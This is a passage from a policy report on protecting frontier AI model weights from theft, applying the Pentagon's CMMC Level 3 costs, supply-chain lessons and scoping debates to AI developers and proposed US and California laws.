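Developers had promised to protect weights before any of these laws existed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed commitments that included investing in safeguards to protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. Several then wrote more specific policies. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended security levels roughly equal to RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4 for particular dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic applied a stricter security standard to Claude Opus 4. The standard was aimed at well-resourced criminals and other attackers outside government, and Anthropic did not claim it would stop the most capable states.

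These policies are more precise than anything SB 53 requires because they name a security level or a kind of attacker. Their weakness is that a company can lower its own target. SB 53 would require it to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days, but not to get anyone's permission.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is much less specific about theft. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control:

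- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave
- a team inside the company that checks those controls
- an independent auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board that receives the reports

The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) are about models that might help with an attack or break into other systems themselves. None of the four layers mentions protecting model weights from theft. A company could satisfy all four while a foreign state copied its best model, unless its auditor chose to look for such theft.

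Unlike SB 53, the accord brings in outside auditors. But it doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and it creates no legal duty. The companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, so they could still add security for model weights themselves.

### Proposals since October 2026

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, starting in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite of a leading House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, that would override only less strict state laws and add reporting and audit duties. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but calls the timing uncertain because Republicans still hold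 the White House. California may move sooner. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state published recommendations for new legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers.

Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own draft AI safety bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an approach limited to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The spending test would include a startup that trains expensive models but sells nothing. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review each developer regularly. The bill would cover Anthropic, and a national law that replaced some state rules would also spare it from complying with several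 states' rules at once.

The proposal closest to a fixed level is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, based on the government's categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Examiners would work inside the companies, as staff of the Defense Contract Management Agency, which also runs the center that inspects contractors for CMMC Level 3, do in weapons factories. Such a scale could tie the security of model weights to what a thief could do with them, but only if the agencies also decide which thieves a developer has to keep out.

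## What the defense case implies for securing frontier AI developers

NIST limited its enhanced requirements to a few programs for reasons that apply at least as well to AI developers. The argument has four steps:

1. Few organizations hold the information that foreign states most want to steal.
2. Protection against state hackers costs each organization a lot, and much of that cost does not shrink with the organization's size.
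3. Skilled security staff are scarce, so a threat hunter who joins one company is not available to another.
4. A government therefore gets more protection from the same money and staff if it requires the top level only from those few organizations.

The first step is stronger for AI than for weapons. Machinists need the drawings of a submarine pump to make it, so the drawings spread through the supply chain. A model's customers and most of its developer's suppliers never need the weights. The third step is easy to quantify. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes 4.2 people, so ten developers would need 42 people and a thousand AI firms 4,200, not counting threat hunters.

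The fourth step follows only if thieves have to get past the few protected organizations. The defense case gives some reasons to doubt this.

### The cost for ten developers and for a thousand firms

The table applies the Pentagon's 2024 cost figures for CMMC Level 3 to AI firms. A larger company would pay $21.1 million upfront and $4.12 million a year, while a small one would pay $2.7 million upfront and $490,000 a year. The figure of one thousand firms is a round number, not an actual count.

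| Who must meet Level 3 | Cost at first | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten developers, at the price for larger companies | $211 million | $41 million |
| A thousand AI firms, of which ten are larger and 990 small | $2.9 billion | $526 million |
| A thousand AI firms, all at the price for larger companies | $21.1 billion | $4.1 billion |

A developer with revenue just above California's $500 million threshold would spend about 5% of its revenue on Level 3 in the first year and 0.8% in later years. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.13% in the first year. A startup with $10 million in revenue would have to spend 32%, even at the lower price for small companies.

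Inspection adds little to the cost of top-tier security. The Department of Defense estimated that a larger company would spend $39,021 on supporting a Level 3 assessment, about 0.2% of the cost of setting up the protections. Letting frontier developers certify themselves would therefore save them almost nothing, and the government would lose its only independent check.

The Pentagon's cost estimates are probably too low for AI developers. They are for companies that already meet the 110 baseline requirements, which a developer without defense contracts may never have tried to meet. They also cover a contractor's network, while an AI developer has to protect its training clusters and every data center where its models run. But even at ten times the estimated cost, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend less than 1.3% of that in the first year.

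### Level 3 and the most capable states

Level 3 costs much less than a defense against the most capable states. The Pentagon's program rule in the Federal Register (2024) has the modest aim of reducing the risk from advanced persistent threats. A state that treats a theft as a top priority, RAND's SL5 attacker, may spend about $1 billion on one operation, 47 times what the Pentagon expects a larger contractor to spend on setting up Level 3. A defender doesn't have to match the attacker's budget, but adding a few analysts won't close a gap this wide.

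Protection at that level also requires different buildings and equipment. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models. Each facility divides its system into strictly separated parts, connects some of them through data diodes (hardware that lets data travel in only one direction), and uses communication protocols with mathematical proofs of correctness. Level 3 requires isolation too, but a company can achieve it with software alone, and none of the 24 requirements calls for data diodes or mathematically proved protocols. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, and an ordinary threat hunter may not recognize their tools.

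Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. The government would probably have to contribute at least intelligence about attackers, since even a rich developer can't buy that. In the meantime, a rule modeled on Level 3 would make routine state operations harder, but a legislature should not describe it as protection against every state.

### Which of the 2019 objections still apply

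The complaint about the cost of a SOC does not apply to rich firms. A developer with $500 million in revenue could employ 42 analysts, enough to keep ten on duty at all hours. At $100,000 each, they would cost $4.2 million a year, less than 1% of revenue. ND-ISAC feared that small contractors would have to move analysts away from the rest of their networks, but this developer would not.

Losing bidders and universities objected that they would pay for networks they rarely or never used. That objection doesn't apply to frontier developers either, because they have valuable weights to protect every day.

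Isolation is a more serious problem for AI developers than it was for contractors. The pump maker could move 12 of its 200 employees to a separate network and leave the others alone. At an AI developer, the people who train, test and adjust the models are a large part of the company, and many of them work with the weights daily. If isolation took 15 minutes a day from each of 500 researchers, the company would lose the working time of almost 16 people. At $500,000 a year per person, that time is worth about $7.8 million, nearly twice the yearly cost of Level 3. The developer may worry even more about falling behind a competitor that does not isolate anything.

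The size of the weights makes them harder to steal, however. An engineer who can see a drawing can remember or photograph it, but a researcher can run experiments on a model without being able to carry it away. If a developer limited all data leaving the research network to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy out a one-terabyte model. That would give the SOC time to notice the theft, and researchers could still use the weights inside the network.

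Limiting traffic does not protect algorithmic insights, which RAND describes as often compact and easy to transfer. A few pages of notes would fit under any limit. Protecting insights means restricting what researchers may discuss and with whom, which slows research much more than a limit on copying. A rule could reasonably require strict protection for weights and a lower level of protection for insights.

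Scope remains unclear for AI developers too, but in a different way: a developer can tell that it is covered, but may not know which of its files are. Developers save many intermediate versions of a model during training, make versions for particular customers, and train smaller models on a larger one's answers. A smaller model may be almost as useful to a thief as the larger one, or worth very little. A rule that covers "model weights" without saying which ones will lead to the same arguments as the term "critical program".

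### Copies outside the developer's network

The Pentagon repeated Katie Arrington's 2019 warning about small suppliers in its 2024 rule, which describes both criminals and states attacking smaller companies at the lower tiers of the supply chain. The rule also cites US agencies' observation that Russian state hackers regularly targeted cleared defense contractors between January 2020 and February 2022. AI developers have suppliers too, and how a supplier should be treated depends on whether it holds the model weights or only has a way to reach them.

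Developers rent much of their computing power, so cloud hosts often hold complete copies of the weights. A thief can take the weights from a host without breaking into the developer. Most hosts of the largest models are big companies that could afford Level 3, so the simplest rule is to require anyone who stores a usable copy to meet the same level as the developer.

Contractors who maintain software or equipment usually hold no copy of the weights, but they may have passwords to the network where the weights are stored. The device rule in Level 3 would suit them. The developer can give a contractor a laptop and narrow permissions for much less than the $2.7 million the contractor would have to spend to reach Level 3 itself.

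Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, can do much of their work by sending questions to the model. If a test requires the weights, the evaluators can work inside the developer's network instead of taking a copy. Requiring a 30-person evaluation group to build its own Level 3 network might leave only the largest evaluators in business.

The hardest case is a small firm that holds a copy of the weights, for example because it licenses a model to run on its own servers. Under CMMC, a subcontractor on a Level 3 contract may need only Level 2, which is defensible when the subcontractor has the drawing of one part. It makes no sense for weights, because anyone who steals one complete copy has the whole model. The developer should have to either require top-level security from the firm or not send it the weights.

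A government also needs to know who holds copies of a model's weights. *Unclassified and Secure* (Gonzales, Harting and colleagues, 2020), a RAND report on small defense firms, proposed a contract clause for the similar problem of finding CUI. Each company would tell the Pentagon whether it held CUI and whether its immediate subcontractors did. The Pentagon would then have at least two declarations about each subcontractor, one from the firm itself and one from its customer, and companies would not have to reveal their suppliers to each other. AI developers could likewise report every organization that holds a copy of their weights, and each of those organizations could report the copies it holds. With ten developers, an official could compare the two sets of reports in an afternoon.

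A law is better suited than a defense contract to securing a frontier AI developer's cloud host, because a law could place a duty directly on the host. In the contract rule it published in the Federal Register (2025), the Pentagon explained that it has no direct contract with subcontractors, and it left their relationship with the main contractor to the companies.

### How the covered group grew

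In 2019, the Pentagon expected 80 companies to need the enhanced requirements. Its estimate rose to 1,487 in 2024, and the 2025 contract rule put the number at 3,380 from the program's fourth year, 42 times the 2019 estimate. Of these, 2,298 are small companies and 1,082 are large. At the 2024 prices, the 3,380 companies would spend $29 billion to set up Level 3.

The Pentagon reached 3,380 by starting with 28,164 companies that win contracts and assuming two bidders for each contract and five subcontractors for each bidder, which gave 337,968 companies. It then assumed that 1% of them would need Level 3. The total includes losing bidders, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier counts. But in 2019 the Pentagon apparently had particular contractors in mind, while by 2025 it was applying a percentage to a total that was itself based mostly on assumptions. An estimate made this way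 grows with the industry, even if the number of critical programs stays the same.

A list of ten AI developers that grew 42-fold would have 420 firms, and the obvious cause would be a fixed threshold for computing power. As chips become cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, including companies far from the frontier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold meant to rise over time, so that it affects only a small number of systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. It also states that any legal threshold must be able to change.

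Both approaches keep the list short by dropping models that are no less dangerous than before. A model that could help someone build a weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2028, even if it is two years behind the frontier by then. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026) models how the cost of reproducing an ability falls after somebody has demonstrated it, so more and more actors have a reason to acquire it. A narrow security rule can delay this spread but not prevent it.

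### What a compute or revenue line misses

In the last version of CMMC before the suspension, designation still depended partly on judgment. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery called the test for Level 3 subjective and doubted that the Pentagon would apply it evenly across contractors. The 2025 rule also left waiver decisions to the program office.

AI laws avoid this problem by using numbers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule in which the regulator compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to entities above it. The report also treats a useful threshold as a compromise between what should attract scrutiny and what can be measured. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls compute thresholds simple and clean but imprecise. Companies could also work around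 a numerical threshold, for instance by building on another company's model and counting only the computing power they added.

The threshold has already missed important models. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), thresholds designed before reasoning models existed would not have captured them, although they were plainly at the frontier. These models get much of their ability from further training after the main training run. A capable newcomer could stay below the threshold in the same way. Its weights would be worth stealing and less secure than those of its larger competitors, so a state would probably target it first.

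The research spending test in Anthropic's draft bill would cover some newcomers that a revenue test misses. The government could cover more of them by keeping the power to designate individual developers below the threshold. It could publish its criteria, give written reasons for each designation, and grant developers the right to appeal that NIST never gave contractors.

Models with open weights, which anyone can download, create a different gap, because a rule against theft has nothing to protect once the developer releases the weights. Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, found that these models trailed the best closed models by about four months in 2026. That is well within the year that *Frontier AI Auditing* uses to define the frontier, so their developers count as frontier developers under that definition.

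The short lag also limits the value of secrecy. If an equivalent model becomes available to everybody after four months, top-tier security for ten developers gives them about four months of exclusive control over each new model. Those months could still be very valuable if software companies use them to fix flaws the new model can find. The lag may be longer for particular dangerous abilities than for performance on general tests. But the short lag suggests that developers should concentrate their strictest protection on their newest models and relax it when an equivalent open model appears, as the EU's code of practice allows.

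### Private property and government contracts

The defense case is least useful as a guide to legal authority, because model weights are private property and the government can't set terms for them as it does for its own information. A company could decline a Pentagon contract if it disliked the terms, but a developer could avoid a statute requiring security only by leaving the jurisdiction.

Defense contractors and AI developers differ less in who pays for security than the Pentagon's 2019 language suggested. That year, the Pentagon described the cost of the enhanced requirements as typically allowable. But in its proposed rule for CMMC, the Department of Defense (2024) wrote that it did not plan to reimburse companies separately and that they could recover their costs through competitively set prices. The 2025 contract rule left the question to the general federal rules on allowable costs.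 A contractor that wins enough work still gets much of its money back from the government. An AI developer would have to recover the cost from its customers, which is easy if the cost is 0.13% of revenue and harder for a company that sells little.

A developer already has reason to protect its weights, since a competitor could use them. The case for a legal duty depends on the harm to other people. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business and the public another $10 billion. A measure that lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point is worth $10 million to the developer and $110 million to the country as a whole. If the measure costs $25 million, the developer will not buy it, although the country would gain. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but a measure that prevents theft is worth less to the developer than to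 the country whenever the public would bear part of the harm.

A statute is also slower to change than a contract rule. The Pentagon suspended Level 3 with a memorandum, and NIST revised its requirements several times between 2019 and 2026. Legislators who want a rule to last should specify in the law who is covered and what the goal is, and leave the list of measures to an agency that can update it.

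In a report on compliance models for AI security, RAND describes four arrangements:

- The government sets standards for developers of high-risk models and enforces them.
- The government authorizes AI developers for federal use.
- An industry consortium certifies companies that comply.
- Companies regulate themselves, while the government helps with standards, intelligence and technical expertise.

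CMMC is closest to federal authorization, and section 1513 of the 2026 defense law follows the same approach. This approach reaches only companies that want to sell to the government. That may include most of the leading developers today, but a developer could avoid the security terms by refusing the contract, and a newcomer might never seek one. Government-enforced standards would cover both. The Pentagon's experience also suggests that government inspectors could inspect frontier developers, because the program rule describes them as best suited to a relatively small group of contractors on high-priority programs. Ten inspections every three years would add little to their work.

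### The arguments for narrow and broad duties

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues for regulating a few firms as companies instead of regulating their models one by one. Models change too fast for that, and developers may soon adjust weights continuously, which would leave no fixed model to regulate. The paper also predicts that the leading firms will have unusually deep effects on the economy and government, which would justify special rules for them. Company-level rules suit security well because a thief may target any of a company's models, whether or not it passed a threshold, and the company's login system protects them all.

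*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also favors regulating a small group, but with heavy duties. Developers would notify the government before a frontier training run, report on their physical security and cybersecurity, and share the results of safety tests. Only those who accepted oversight would be allowed to train potentially risky frontier systems. Ten large companies could feasibly meet these duties, though it would be unreasonable to impose them on a thousand startups. The weakness of this approach is that the government must correctly identify which companies to regulate.

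Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with fewer resources, so criminals may soon be able to do what only states could do before. Firms too small to interest a foreign intelligence service would then face attacks of similar quality, which is one argument for broader security duties. *Frontier AI Auditing* already proposes a scope beyond the largest models, covering whole AI systems, any general-purpose model within a year of the best, and possibly some dangerous specialized systems. However, it also calls for thresholds that leave room for beneficial innovation.

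The broader view is more convincing about who will face capable attackers, so firms below the top tier need some minimum level of security. That alone doesn't justify requiring Level 3 of all of them. At the Pentagon's prices, Level 3 would cost a thousand AI firms at least $2.9 billion, and many would be protecting models that anyone could replace with a free download.

### A baseline for the firms below the line

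AI rules mostly have no equivalent of the 110 requirements beneath the Pentagon's top tier. A baseline for AI firms could be much shorter and might require multifactor authentication, company-owned devices for anyone who can copy weights, records of every copy, and prompt reports of theft. The 2019 audit found contractors failing at measures as simple as these, and nothing suggests that AI startups are better at them.

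Requiring baseline security from most AI firms would cost much less than requiring top-tier security from all of them. The Small Business Administration estimated that a small defense supplier would spend about $388,600 to implement all 110 requirements and assess itself. At that rate, 990 small AI firms would spend $385 million. Adding Level 3 for ten developers brings the total to about $600 million, roughly a fifth of the $2.9 billion for Level 3 at all 1,000 firms. Covering fewer firms would cost even less, and those whose models are no better than what anyone can download could be exempt.

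The July 2026 suspension stopped Level 3 because of complaints about Level 2, which shows that an expensive baseline can halt the top tier too. An AI law should let government inspectors examine the top developers directly, without waiting for private assessors to certify thousands of smaller firms.

Small firms could also get help with security, either instead of a duty or in addition to one. Gonzales and colleagues concluded that most small defense firms, and some medium-sized ones, could not afford the protections the Pentagon wanted. They cited the security company Sera-Brynn's finding that, as of July 2019, no defense firm had fully implemented SP 800-171. They proposed that the Pentagon buy security tools in bulk and give them to eligible firms free or at a discount. In return, the firms would send security data, stripped of personal and proprietary information, to a security operations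 center that served only the defense industry. Either the Pentagon or a commercial company could run the center.

A shared SOC would suit small AI firms. An attacker who breaks into one startup will probably try the same method on others, and analysts who watch many firms can warn the rest. Many of these firms would be reluctant to send the government data about their networks, so a commercial SOC would probably attract more of them. Gonzales and colleagues thought the most cost-effective version might be a secure cloud, where each firm had its own separate area and kept no sensitive files on its premises. Small AI firms usually rent computing power already, so moving to a secure cloud would be easier for them than for a machine shop. But a single break-in at the cloud provider could expose many firms' models.

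The report also justified the subsidy by comparing it to policing, on the grounds that companies are entitled to some protection from foreign states, as they are from ordinary criminals. This argument is reasonable for a startup whose stolen model could harm the public, but much weaker for a company with billions in revenue. Gonzales and colleagues themselves wanted to limit the full benefits to firms that held important information and supplied critical technology.

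Free help does not reach many firms by itself. The Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center already offers defense contractors free security services, according to its *Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment Overview*. Nextgov's *The Pentagon wants to help boost cybersecurity for small contractors* (2024) reported that about 1,500 companies used the center's voluntary services, less than 1% of the estimated 200,000 or more that contract with the department. Stacy Bostjanick, who led the Pentagon's work on contractors' cybersecurity, said she was looking forward to "a problem with too many people in the program." Some companies may not have known about the services, and others may have had no sensitive information to protect. Free tools for AI firms would probably also see low uptake unless a baseline rule gave firms a reason to sign up.
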